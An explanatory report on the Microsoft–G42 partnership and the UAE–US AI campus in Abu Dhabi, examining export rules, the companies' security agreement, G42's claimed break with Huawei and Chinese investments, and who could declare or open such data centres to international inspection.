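# The Microsoft–G42 deal and the Abu Dhabi AI campus: who controls the data centres and who could open them to inspection

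## What are the Microsoft–G42 deal and the Abu Dhabi AI campus?

Microsoft announced on 15 April 2024 that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The investment came with the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, a contract on security and the responsible use of AI that the two companies drew up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. In May 2025 the presidents of the two countries unveiled the UAE–US AI Campus, a group of data centres with a planned combined capacity of 5 gigawatts that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi, the UAE's capital. It would be the largest AI campus outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

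Both projects depend on American chips, and the US government controls their export. In July 2026 it changed its export rules so that G42 and a short list of other recipients could receive the most advanced chips in the UAE without a licence. The land and electricity are Emirati, but American companies will run much of the hardware. States that wanted to limit or monitor the most powerful AI systems would need to know where such hardware is and what it is being used for, and for a site like this one it is not obvious which government could tell them.

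### Data centres, megawatts and chips

A data centre is a building full of computers that serve users elsewhere over a network. Most of the computing in an AI data centre happens on specialised chips that do many simple calculations at once. Developers use these chips to train AI models, which means using large amounts of data to adjust a model's internal numbers, and then to run the finished models for customers. "AI compute" covers both the chips and the data centres that house them.

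Engineers measure data centres in megawatts because electricity is the firmest limit on their capacity. Power supply and cooling determine how much hardware of any generation can run at once, whereas a count of chips is less useful because models change every year or two. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. A current top-end Nvidia chip draws roughly two kilowatts, including its share of the servers, cabling and cooling. At that rate, a gigawatt would power about half a million chips, and the full campus would power about two and a half million.

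The Middle East has roughly 1 gigawatt of data-centre capacity today, according to figures from the property firm JLL cited by the business news outlet EnterpriseAM, so the five-gigawatt campus would have five times the region's current capacity. Reuters reported in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) that the first gigawatt will cost $30 billion. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) gives "more than $30 billion" for all five gigawatts, which looks far too low if Reuters is right about the first.

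Governments treat the chips as strategic partly because the same hardware can serve a bank, a laboratory or an army. No rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, EnterpriseAM reports, and the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. Whoever controls Nvidia's exports therefore has considerable say over who can build advanced AI. On 15 November 2026, ten governments, including those of the United States and the UAE, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI supply chains. They declared that theft or illicit transfer of the sensitive technologies "would confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage", according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard also cited military use when it said that it had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because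 the site had helped to provide intelligence to the US military.

### The parties

G42 is the UAE's leading AI company. Reuters reports that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls it. He also chairs the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which the Commerce Department's announcement names alongside him. He therefore controls the company building the campus, and his government role would presumably cover foreign inspectors in the UAE.

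G42's cloud unit, Core42, sells computing to customers such as First Abu Dhabi Bank, the largest bank in the UAE. Khazna, another part of the group, builds the data centres. MGX, Abu Dhabi's state-backed AI investment company, is separate from G42 and holds stakes in the American AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

Microsoft is a shareholder in G42 and a supplier to it. Its president, Brad Smith, took a seat on G42's board, and G42 agreed to move its data platform onto Microsoft's cloud. G42 is building Stargate UAE, the campus's first 1-gigawatt cluster, which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Oracle, a database and cloud company, are to operate. The cluster's first 200 megawatts were due to start operating in 2026. Nvidia designs and sells the chips. The network-equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investment group SoftBank are also partners in the cluster.

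The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, decides who may receive the chips. It also has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities.

### What an export licence is

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient abroad. The seller applies, and officials consider the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use before deciding. American rules also cover re-export from one foreign country to another and transfers within a foreign country, so a controlled chip already in Abu Dhabi may need a new licence before it is transferred to someone else.

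Before July 2026, even Microsoft and OpenAI needed licences to bring advanced chips to their planned data centres in the UAE. The process could take months and often ran late, Wall Street Journal reporters wrote in the Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), BIS kept the general licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE but exempted UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies with their subsidiaries. The eight companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

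Washington has kept revising the rules since. A company in China can use advanced chips without smuggling them if it rents time on them in a third country, and in November 2026 BIS (2026) issued a rule against such remote access. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or other states under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the same week President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build data centres overseas, which runs counter to the July rule.

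### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | G42 becomes an early partner for Microsoft's cloud service for governments and regulated industries | Microsoft |
| 15 April 2024 | Microsoft announces its $1.5 billion investment in G42, together with the Assurance Agreement | Microsoft |
| September 2024 | The United States designates the UAE a Major Defense Partner | Federal Register |
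| 15 May 2025 | The two presidents unveil the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi | U.S. Department of Commerce |
| 2025 | Washington approves G42's purchase of chips equal to as many as 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, its first large approval for the company | EnterpriseAM |
| February 2026 | The Iran war begins; Iran fires missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces | Reuters |
| March 2026 | Iranian attacks damage two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain | Reuters |
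| April 2026 | Iran's armed forces name Stargate UAE as a potential target | Reuters |
| 10 July 2026 | The BIS rule on licence-free chips for approved entities in the UAE takes effect | Federal Register |
| 15 November 2026 | The United States, the UAE and eight other states sign the San Francisco Declaration | The National |
| 19 November 2026 | The BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect | Morrison Foerster |
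| 20 November 2026 | President Trump threatens to tax American companies that build data centres abroad | The National |
| 6 April 2027 | Licence-free access for G42 and Core42 expires unless BIS decides otherwise | Federal Register |

At two kilowatts each, the chips approved in 2025 would use about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. The July 2026 rule did not cap the number of chips.

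### Who could declare and open the data centres?

If an international agreement required states to declare their large AI data centres and open them to inspection, who could do this for the data centres in the UAE?

A declaration is a formal statement by a state, under an agreement, of what facilities and equipment it has. An inspection is a check of a facility by people independent of its operator. In nuclear safeguards, the familiar model, states report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the agency's inspectors visit to check the reports. A uranium plant usually belongs to the state that reports it, or is at least under its authority, but an AI data centre may be under the authority of two states.

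The host state is the state where the data centre stands, which for the campus is the UAE. The operator is the company that runs the computers day to day, and it may own neither the building nor the chips. The home state is the state where the operator has its headquarters. Stargate UAE's operators are OpenAI and Oracle, so its home state is the United States. At Lake Mariner in New York State, where Core42 is expanding a site from 18 to 60 megawatts, the United States is the host state and the UAE is the home state.

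Where G42 or Core42 runs machines inside the Emirates, the host and home states are currently the same, but that may change. Under the July 2026 rule, the two companies must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to BIS to keep their status. Nobody outside the Commerce Department seems to know what the phrase requires. *Will G42 become a US company?* (EnterpriseAM, 2026) reports that export-control lawyers had never seen such language before and could not say whether incorporation in an American state would be enough or whether American investors would need a majority. The Wall Street Journal's sources said in July that Emirati officials had indicated a plan for majority American ownership. G42's statement to EnterpriseAM in the autumn made no commitment. If G42 moved its headquarters to the United States, that country would become the home state of its Emirati data centres.

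Each government could supply only part of what a declaration and an inspection would need. The UAE can let inspectors onto its territory, but it may not be able to say what an American company is computing there. The United States can give orders to American companies, but it cannot grant entry to Emirati land. Even a host government cannot always enter a data centre on its own territory. Estonia keeps copies of its core government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. The two governments agreed to that in advance. Whether Washington and Abu Dhabi have a comparable understanding about the campus is not public.

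The war has also made disclosure riskier. In April 2026, before the site's location was publicly known, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purported to show it. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Four Reuters sources said the UAE would now probably spread the later phases across the country, and officials were considering putting some facilities underground or inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. If the later phases are dispersed, a declaration would have to cover a network of sites instead of one campus, and the UAE government, having seen missiles hit data centres, has a reason to keep the list short and secret.

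No agreement in force in late November 2026 appears to require any of this. The San Francisco Declaration covers a similar subject, but it aims to keep hostile outsiders away from AI technology, whereas an inspection regime would have to let some outsiders in. Its signatories say they will work together to stop the theft and smuggling of the technology and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that its supply chains rely on, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Neither VOA nor The National reports any duty to list data centres or to admit foreign officials to them.

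The United States and China have agreed on even less. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In September, officials of the two countries had discussed a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operational by mid-November. Even a working channel would share news of accidents but not the location of the chips.

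Under the framework of May 2025, the UAE committed to preventing the diversion of chips, and the US and UAE governments promised to strengthen checks on who rents the computing. Nothing in the announcement obliges either government to share information with a third state or an international body. The July 2026 rule is a US regulation, which BIS can rewrite by itself. There may also be terms that neither government has published, so the absence of a duty to inform outsiders is a finding about public commitments only. Hdeel Abdelhady, an export-controls lawyer in Washington, told EnterpriseAM of the wider relationship that "we don't know what all of the considerations are". Among the public commitments that bear on G42's data centres, the Assurance Agreement of 2024 is the oldest and the only one to which the companies themselves are parties.

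## What did Microsoft and G42 promise in 2024, and to whom?

Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, but neither its announcement nor its later statement on the deal gives the stake's size. It is therefore hard to say how much influence the shares carry beyond Brad Smith's one seat on the board. G42's payments for Azure, Microsoft's cloud, would return much of the investment to Microsoft, according to Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024).

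In exchange, G42 gained access to AI chips that it could not then buy without an American licence. It could use the chips in a Microsoft data centre in the UAE and sell Microsoft services that ran on such chips, according to The New York Times' *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, draws on interviews by four researchers who visited the UAE in October 2024. G42 executives told them that they had wanted a partnership and had not been looking for capital. Microsoft executives told them that G42's plan for a data centre in Kenya had persuaded Microsoft's leaders to invest.

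The US government had its own reasons to want the deal. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security terms for this and other partnerships. Fortune (2024) reported that Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology adviser, called the deal a "positive development" because it had pushed out Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker.

### The $15.2 billion programme

The shares account for about a tenth of what Microsoft plans to spend in the UAE. In November 2025, Microsoft put the total at $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029, including just over $7.3 billion by the end of 2025. A little over $10 billion of the total is capital spending, mostly on data centres. About $3.6 billion is local operating expenses and the cost of goods sold, which few companies would count as investment.

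When CSIS visited, G42 and its subsidiary Khazna were building three data centres for Microsoft, two of 30 megawatts and one of 100 megawatts in the northern emirate of Ajman. Together they could hold the equivalent of nearly 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, an older model than those now going to the campus. Microsoft is not among the announced partners in Stargate UAE, the largest Emirati cluster, so the machines covered by the 2024 promises are partly different from those in that cluster.

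The UAE's public sector is a major customer. In March 2025 the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced an agreement with Microsoft and Core42 on a cloud for government services. By July 2026 Microsoft's Copilot assistant was on the computers of 35,000 Abu Dhabi government employees, according to Semafor's *Microsoft deepens AI ties with UAE to automate government work* (2026).

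### An "intergovernmental" agreement between two companies

In November 2025, Microsoft described the Assurance Agreement as a binding framework "between two private companies", although the April 2024 announcement referred to assurances to both governments. Despite its treaty-like name, that description distinguishes it from agreements between the two governments, such as the nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and the UAE signed in 2009.

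The two descriptions fit together. *Microsoft's UAE deal could transfer key U.S. chips and AI technology abroad* (Nellis, 2024), a Reuters report that draws on an interview with Smith and other Microsoft executives, says the contract requires each company to give security assurances to its own home government. The two governments had no direct agreement on transfers of sensitive technology. They concluded a separate agreement on AI cooperation in September 2024, CSIS notes, but nothing public suggests that it made either of them a party to the companies' contract. Raimondo told The New York Times that her side had been "extensively briefed" and was comfortable with the terms. Smith called the provisions for her approval "informal" and said it was pretty clear whether this secretary approved of something. Approval of that sort counts for little once the secretary leaves office, as Raimondo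 did nine months later.

Only the two companies can clearly enforce the agreement. Microsoft told Reuters that it could impose financial penalties on G42 and enforce them through arbitration in London. Arbitration is a private hearing whose outcome courts in many countries will enforce, so Microsoft could seize G42's assets abroad without going through the Emirati courts. Neither government has a known right to bring such a case. Washington's real sanction is its power to refuse chips, which lies outside the contract. The companies have not made public what G42 could do if Microsoft broke the agreement.

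The text of the agreement appears never to have been published. In May 2024 Nellis reported that the safeguards were not public and that some members of Congress doubted whether they were adequate. Eighteen months later Microsoft was still describing the agreement by its subject headings without releasing it. The company says that it consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses of Congress during the drafting and adapted the text to their suggestions, so some people in Washington must know at least part of what a draft contained. Their knowledge does not give a foreign government or an international inspectorate a document it could hold the companies to.

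The two companies can presumably amend the contract, as parties to a contract normally can, but it is unknown whether they must ask either government first. Some of G42's obligations can also change without an amendment, because G42 has to comply with American regulations as they evolve. American officials can therefore tighten or loosen those obligations by changing the rules. For example, G42's promise to obey US export rules became easier to keep when BIS dropped the licence requirement for G42 in July 2026.

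### The known commitments

Microsoft's statements say what subjects the agreement covers but give few of its terms. The more specific terms come from Microsoft executives' remarks to Reuters and from The New York Times, which mostly doesn't name its sources for them. Two congressional documents from July 2024 add a little more: a letter to the White House from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) and the House Select Committee on the CCP, and the Select Committee's *Summary of Select Committee Inquiry into Microsoft/G42 Partnership* (2024).

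| Subject | Commitment | Source | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber and physical security | Both companies meet or exceed US standards | Microsoft, 2025 | Company statement |
| Export compliance | Both obey US and international trade laws | Microsoft, 2024 | Company statement |
| Export compliance | Both meet or exceed US standards on export controls and technology transfer | Microsoft, 2025 | Company statement |
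| Export compliance | G42 follows US regulations as they change | Nellis | Microsoft executives |
| Customer checks | Both meet or exceed US standards for identifying customers | Microsoft, 2025 | Company statement |
| Customer checks | G42 establishes who uses Microsoft's technology and does not let Chinese firms train AI models with it | Nellis | Microsoft executives |
| Responsible use | Both meet or exceed US standards on data protection and responsible AI | Microsoft, 2025 | Company statement |
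| Responsible use | G42 does not use the technology for surveillance | The New York Times | Press report, no named source |
| Responsible use | G42 seeks permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries | The New York Times | Press report, no named source |
| Chips and model weights | The agreement authorises no transfer of chips or AI models | The New York Times | Raimondo, on the record |
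| Chips and model weights | Microsoft restricts transfers of sensitive technology to G42 in the first phase | House Foreign Affairs Committee | Letter from two committee chairmen |
| Chinese ties | G42 stops using Huawei equipment | The New York Times | Press report, no named source |
| Chinese ties | Microsoft winds down G42's investments in China | House Select Committee on the CCP | Committee summary |
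| Oversight | Microsoft may audit G42's use of its technology | The New York Times | Press report, no named source |
| Oversight | Microsoft may impose financial penalties and enforce them in London | Nellis | Microsoft executives |
| Oversight | Each company gives security assurances to its home government | Nellis | Microsoft executives |

The best-documented commitments are also the vaguest. How much a promise to "meet or exceed" US standards requires depends on which standards the agreement names. G42 showed the CSIS researchers documents listing more than 100 security controls from a catalogue kept by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. But G42 had adopted those controls voluntarily, and one of its executives said that its measures went beyond what either the US government or Microsoft required, so the list is poor evidence of G42's obligations.

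The more specific terms also have gaps. According to Nellis, the restriction on Chinese firms concerns training AI models, so a Chinese customer might still be able to run a finished model unless the customer checks or US rules prevented it. The ban on surveillance depends on a definition that nobody has published, and surveillance was part of G42's business when it signed.

### What became of the second phase?

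The deal had two phases. In the first, G42 used Microsoft's computing and Microsoft kept control of the hardware. In the second, Microsoft could have sent advanced chips and model weights to the UAE. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. In April 2024 the parties had not yet negotiated this phase. The Circuit's *Second Thoughts* (2024), citing Politico, described initial talks in May. By July the two House chairmen understood that negotiations were under way, and they wanted much stronger safeguards than those of the first phase.

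Smith gave Reuters no timetable, but the Commerce Department first had to approve, and Microsoft had to find a way to protect the weights. Approval for chips meant an export licence, but no US regulation at the time restricted the export of AI models. Protection of the weights, Microsoft's most valuable technology, would therefore have depended on the contract and the secretary's informal consent.

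The technical condition was harder to meet. A company can encrypt weights in storage, but Smith said that it could not yet encrypt them in use, and he estimated that promising methods were at least a year away. In May 2024 Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault" as an interim measure, which would physically separate the parts of a data centre that held the chips and weights and restrict entry to them. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft built one in the UAE.

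No one appears to have announced that the second phase began, and Microsoft's November 2025 account does not mention phases. The chips arrived anyway, through export licences that Washington granted case by case. Albergotti (2024) reported for the news site Semafor in September 2024, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that the US government had approved a sale of Nvidia chips, including H100s, to G42 itself earlier that year. Later in 2024 Washington let Microsoft send advanced chips to one of its own facilities in the UAE, according to GZERO Media's *Microsoft gets OK to send chips to the UAE*, which cites Axios.

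The US then treated the two companies differently. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that in October 2025 American companies had approval to ship chips to the UAE, while G42's further licences were still unresolved. G42 received its first large approval after that, and the exemption followed in July 2026. Smith had predicted in 2024 that the affair would end in an export regime that applied broadly and "not just to Microsoft and G42". He was roughly right, and one result is that the private contract no longer decides whether G42 gets chips, if it ever did.

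Less is known about the weights. Microsoft says it uses its chips in the UAE to provide access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, open-source developers and Microsoft itself. A model's weights have to be on the machines that run it, so Microsoft presumably already controls copies of some of the leading American models in Emirati data centres. There is no public sign that it has given such copies to G42. Who controls which weights would matter to an inspector, because the same building could contain weights that G42 owns and weights that it must never see.

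### The agreement as a means of verification

An outsider could not rely on the known terms of this agreement to learn what is happening in the data centres. They govern how the companies behave, but none requires either company to state how many chips it has, where they are or what they are computing, which is the information a declaration would have to contain. The assurances to the two governments might include some of it, but no outsider has seen them.

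Microsoft itself checks G42's compliance. It has strong reasons to do this well, since a leak through G42 would expose its own technology and it could lose the goodwill of the officials who license its exports. G42 also runs much of its business on Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft can observe a good deal remotely. But Microsoft owns part of G42 and sells to it, and Microsoft's president sits on G42's board. Any fine Microsoft imposed on G42 would reduce the value of its own stake.

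The audit right is also narrow. The New York Times reports that it covers G42's use of Microsoft's technology. On the public terms, it would not obviously cover chips that G42 buys directly from Nvidia, or a cluster that G42 builds for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, such as Stargate UAE.

There is also no known provision for anyone to audit Microsoft. Shortly before the deal, a US government review board sharply criticised the company over a breach in which Chinese hackers obtained data from senior officials. Microsoft says it has built a strong compliance system based on industry practice and auditing standards. Its November 2025 statement gave no results from any audit of Microsoft or G42.

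Others have examined G42's security, but none had an inspector's independence. G42 hired US defence contractors to attack its data centres' defences to find weak points, Albergotti reported. CSIS, citing Semafor, describes this work as auditing, but a company that hires its own testers normally decides what they examine and who reads the results. The CSIS researchers toured a 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. They found it consistent with ordinary commercial practice but said they could not fully verify G42's wider claims. The UAE government had paid the travel costs of some of the group. Even an independent tour would show locks and cameras but not who had rented the chips the month before.

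G42 has information that could help answer that question. Its systems record activity throughout its data centres and can flag changes in computing load that suggest a customer is training a very large model, according to Albergotti. A spokesman told Semafor in October 2025 that G42's security framework provided "verifiable assurance" against diversion or misuse. The records might well allow someone to verify that claim, but G42 would have to hand them over, and no known term of the agreement gives a foreign government the right to ask for them.

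If something went wrong, a regulator would not necessarily find out through the agreement. Each company answers to its own government, and for G42 that is the UAE, whose national security adviser is G42's chairman. G42 documents that CSIS saw include a duty to notify BIS of non-compliance, but that duty comes from US export licences, which G42 has not needed for new chips since July 2026. A sale could change G42's position again. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 had discussed selling a majority stake to American companies, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. If G42 became an American company, both parties would presumably give their assurances to Washington, and the contract would no longer require either to report to Abu Dhabi.

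The only publicly known penalty for a breach is financial. Arbitration is usually confidential, so Microsoft and G42 could settle a serious violation without the public in either country, or any third government, learning of it. Microsoft could presumably also cut G42 off from Azure, which would hurt G42 far more than a fine, but neither company has described that as a remedy under the agreement. No known term would require G42 to give up chips or close a facility.

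Microsoft says it checked one commitment in person. Its officials told the CSIS researchers that Microsoft staff had visited G42's facilities and seen workers remove and discard Huawei equipment.

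## How was G42's break with Huawei and Chinese investments checked?

Microsoft's visit is the only publicly known occasion on which outsiders watched G42 get rid of Chinese equipment, and it covered only one part of what G42 claimed. From late 2023, G42 said that it was ending its purchases from Huawei, removing Chinese hardware from its data centres and selling its shares in Chinese companies. The break helped clear the way for Microsoft's investment and later for American chips. It is also the best available test of whether outsiders could check a promise about G42's facilities.

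### The ties that worried Washington

Huawei supplied G42 with servers and other data-centre equipment, Fortune (2023) reported. Huawei engineers moved freely through Abu Dhabi's most sensitive technical sites while designing large AI training centres, according to Wildcats and Black Sheep's *A Spymaster Sheikh Controls a $1.5 Trillion Fortune*, which reproduces a magazine feature on Sheikh Tahnoon. People who design a data centre still know its layout after the servers are removed.

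G42 also owned shares in Chinese companies. Its investment arm, 42XFund, bought a stake of more than $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023). G42 also held stakes in the phone maker Honor and the server maker xFusion, which Huawei sold in 2020 and 2021.

During the pandemic G42 worked with BGI, a Chinese genomics company, on a large Covid testing centre. US officials warned that donated Covid tests might have given G42 access to Americans' genetic information, Fortune reported, citing The New York Times. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, replied that the company had always handled data carefully.

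Xiao was a further worry. He grew up in China, studied in Hawaii and worked for the American software company MicroStrategy. He then ran the AI division of DarkMatter, an Emirati company that helped the authorities spy on activists and journalists, and later gave up his US citizenship for an Emirati one. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a July 2026 Wall Street Journal report that intercepted communications had shown China planning to use its relationship with G42 to steal American technology. This is evidence of what China wanted, but G42 may or may not have gone along with it.

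### Where the China portfolio went

A senior G42 representative told the CSIS researchers that the company had "willingly" sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. In February 2024 Xiao said that all of G42's China investments were "already divested" and that it no longer needed a physical presence there, according to Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure* (2024) reports that Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the news the same month. He was responding to press reports that relied on G42's own statements. None of these accounts names a buyer or a price.

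The accounts also conflict on when G42 sold its Chinese investments. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment* (Lim, 2024) described G42 in June 2024 as still divesting, based on an April Bloomberg report. In July, the House committee's summary listed winding down G42's Chinese investments among Microsoft's tasks. Neither account is consistent with a complete sale in November 2023.

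That July, Bloomberg (2024) offered a likely explanation. People familiar with the matter said that Lunate, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, had taken over management of 42XFund, which held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Lunate belongs to International Holding Company, a conglomerate chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon and majority-owned by his private firm, Royal Group, which is also G42's parent company. G42 referred questions to the fund, which did not answer, and the UAE government did not respond.

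If Bloomberg's sources were right, the fund moved from one part of Sheikh Tahnoon's business empire to another. That took the shares off G42's books but, unlike a sale to outsiders, left him with an interest in how the Chinese companies fared. The CSIS researchers judged the transfer closer to a reorganisation than to a true divestment. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee went further and described it as a reported attempt to obscure G42's ties to Beijing, but they relied only on press reports.

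G42 may still have kept its promise as written. Bloomberg could not establish exactly what the company had agreed with the Biden administration, in their secret understanding, to do with its Chinese assets. If the promise covered only G42's own holdings, moving them to Lunate would have satisfied it.

### What happened to the hardware

The evidence for the hardware removal is better, because somebody saw part of the removal. In late 2023 Xiao promised only to phase out purchases from Huawei. By October 2024, G42 representatives were telling the CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped $1.7–2 billion worth of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's. One of them admitted that a sizeable portion of it had already lost much of its value.

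The Wall Street Journal's July 2026 investigation gave a much smaller figure. G42 removed about $150 million worth of Huawei equipment, according to *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, a summary of the investigation by the Belarusian news site Nasha Niva. *WSJ*, a summary by the Israeli site NEWSru.co.il, attributes the figure to G42 itself. The larger figure covers all Chinese hardware and may reflect purchase prices, while the smaller one may cover only Huawei equipment at its remaining value. Nobody has published a list that would explain the difference.

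The CSIS researchers did not report how many sites the Microsoft staff had visited or how much of the equipment they had seen removed. Khazna alone reportedly had 24 data centres in the UAE at the time. Seeing equipment removed from one hall would show that the removal was happening, but not that it was complete.

Even if G42 removed every Huawei server it owned, a shareholder in Khazna, its data-centre builder, could still be working with Huawei. The state-owned telecoms company e& held 40 per cent of Khazna when the CSIS researchers wrote. In February 2024, the same month Xiao declared the China investments sold, e& signed a new agreement with Huawei on energy-efficient networks that also covered e&'s data centres.

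### The checks by the US government

In June 2023, US officials gave Sheikh Tahnoon a list of demands that included an independent audit of G42 to confirm the break, and he agreed, according to Nasha Niva's summary of the Journal's investigation. Another summary, NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*, also says he agreed to outside compliance checks. No report of such an audit appears to be public, though a confidential audit may exist. There also appears to be no public US government finding that G42 had completed the break.

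Alan Estevez, who then ran BIS, visited Abu Dhabi and concluded that G42 was keeping its commitments. Others in the Biden administration were less sure, and the White House turned to the CIA, which sent John Gannon, a senior officer, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover. For more than six months he told Sheikh Tahnoon what G42 had to change. When intelligence contradicted Xiao's assurances, Gannon quietly told Xiao or the Emirati authorities, and the problem soon disappeared.

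Gannon's work was the closest of the known checks to a real one, because he could compare Xiao's promises with information that G42 did not control. The summaries imply that some of Xiao's assurances were untrue when he gave them. But Gannon was also helping G42 to pass, and critics in the administration said he had grown too close to the Emirati leadership. A company that learns what the intelligence services have noticed can fix the problem or hide it better, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which it has done.

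Xiao also offered the Americans access to G42's data centres and employees. The published summaries do not establish whether anyone took up the offer, or on what terms. *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026), a commentary on the Journal's story in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, claims that American intelligence found nothing beyond ordinary business dealings. That is hard to reconcile with the contradictions Gannon reportedly raised. According to the commentary, G42 replaced its Chinese equipment with Cisco's and then received export licences.

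The Trump administration ignored warnings from career Commerce Department staff about giving the UAE more technology, according to Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access*, which relies on three former officials and two other people. The staff were concerned about Huawei and about unsecured systems at G42 that third parties could reach. Two summaries of the article disagree on whether G42 still used Huawei equipment. Mail.ru's *Politico* says G42 uses it, while Kayhan's *U.S. Barters Advanced Chips for UAE's Role in Terrorist War on Iran* refers to G42's "earlier dependence" on it. Both are weak sources, since Kayhan is a hardline Iranian daily and Mail.ru's summary wrongly names Xiao as the head of Core42. If the staff meant that G42 was still using the equipment in 2025, G42's account of removing it was false or incomplete.

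### The missile allegation

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 that G42 technology had been transferred to Huawei. China then used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. The technology included software that optimises a missile's flight. American officials believed that it would give Chinese pilots more time to target American fighters in a war over Taiwan.

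G42 called the allegations "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). None of the accounts includes a response from the UAE government.

According to *Big Expose*, by the Indian news site India.com, six people familiar with the matter spoke to the Financial Times, but only two said the technology had gone to Huawei. All six were anonymous, and the intelligence remains secret. It was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. Later accounts have made stronger claims. The Senate Democratic staff wrote that G42 had supplied "U.S. technology", whereas Middle East Eye describes the technology only as G42's.

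The alleged transfer happened before G42 promised to leave China, so it cannot show that the company broke its word. It does show that the promise needed to cover software and engineering advice, which can be sent by email and which an inspector counting servers would have no reason to notice. The allegation also affects how much weight to put on Washington's approval of the Microsoft deal in 2024. If the report is accurate, some US officials knew of the intelligence by then, and the government approved the deal anyway, either because it thought the evidence was weak or because it thought G42 could be won over.

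### What a sound check would have needed

Anyone checking the hardware removal would first have needed an agreed definition of Chinese equipment. A search for Huawei's name could miss servers from xFusion, and most American servers contain some Chinese parts. They would then have needed a list of what G42 owned before the removal, compiled from purchase records and a walk through every site. Without that list, an outsider could not test whether G42 had removed all of its Chinese equipment.

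| Step | What it would establish | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory before removal | How much Chinese equipment G42 had, and where | Two dollar totals that differ more than tenfold |
| Serial numbers | That each machine on the list left the site | No published list |
| Disposal records | That contractors destroyed the machines and did not pass them to another company | Microsoft staff saw workers discard some Huawei equipment |
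| Second inventory and network tests | That no Chinese equipment remained in use | G42 hired contractors to attack its defences, but no known search for Chinese equipment |
| Right to return | That nobody reinstalled equipment later | Xiao's offer of access, and Microsoft's reported right to audit use of its own technology |

A network scan can pick out most Huawei equipment that is switched on, because part of each device's hardware address normally identifies its manufacturer. The scan would miss unplugged machines and any device whose address someone had altered. Testers would also need to monitor the data leaving the site, since a Chinese supplier could keep remote access through maintenance software on another company's machine.

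Checking the share sales would have required different documents: the contract, the price, the fund's ownership records and the name of the person who ultimately controlled the buyer. These would have shown within a day whether the buyer was independent of Sheikh Tahnoon.

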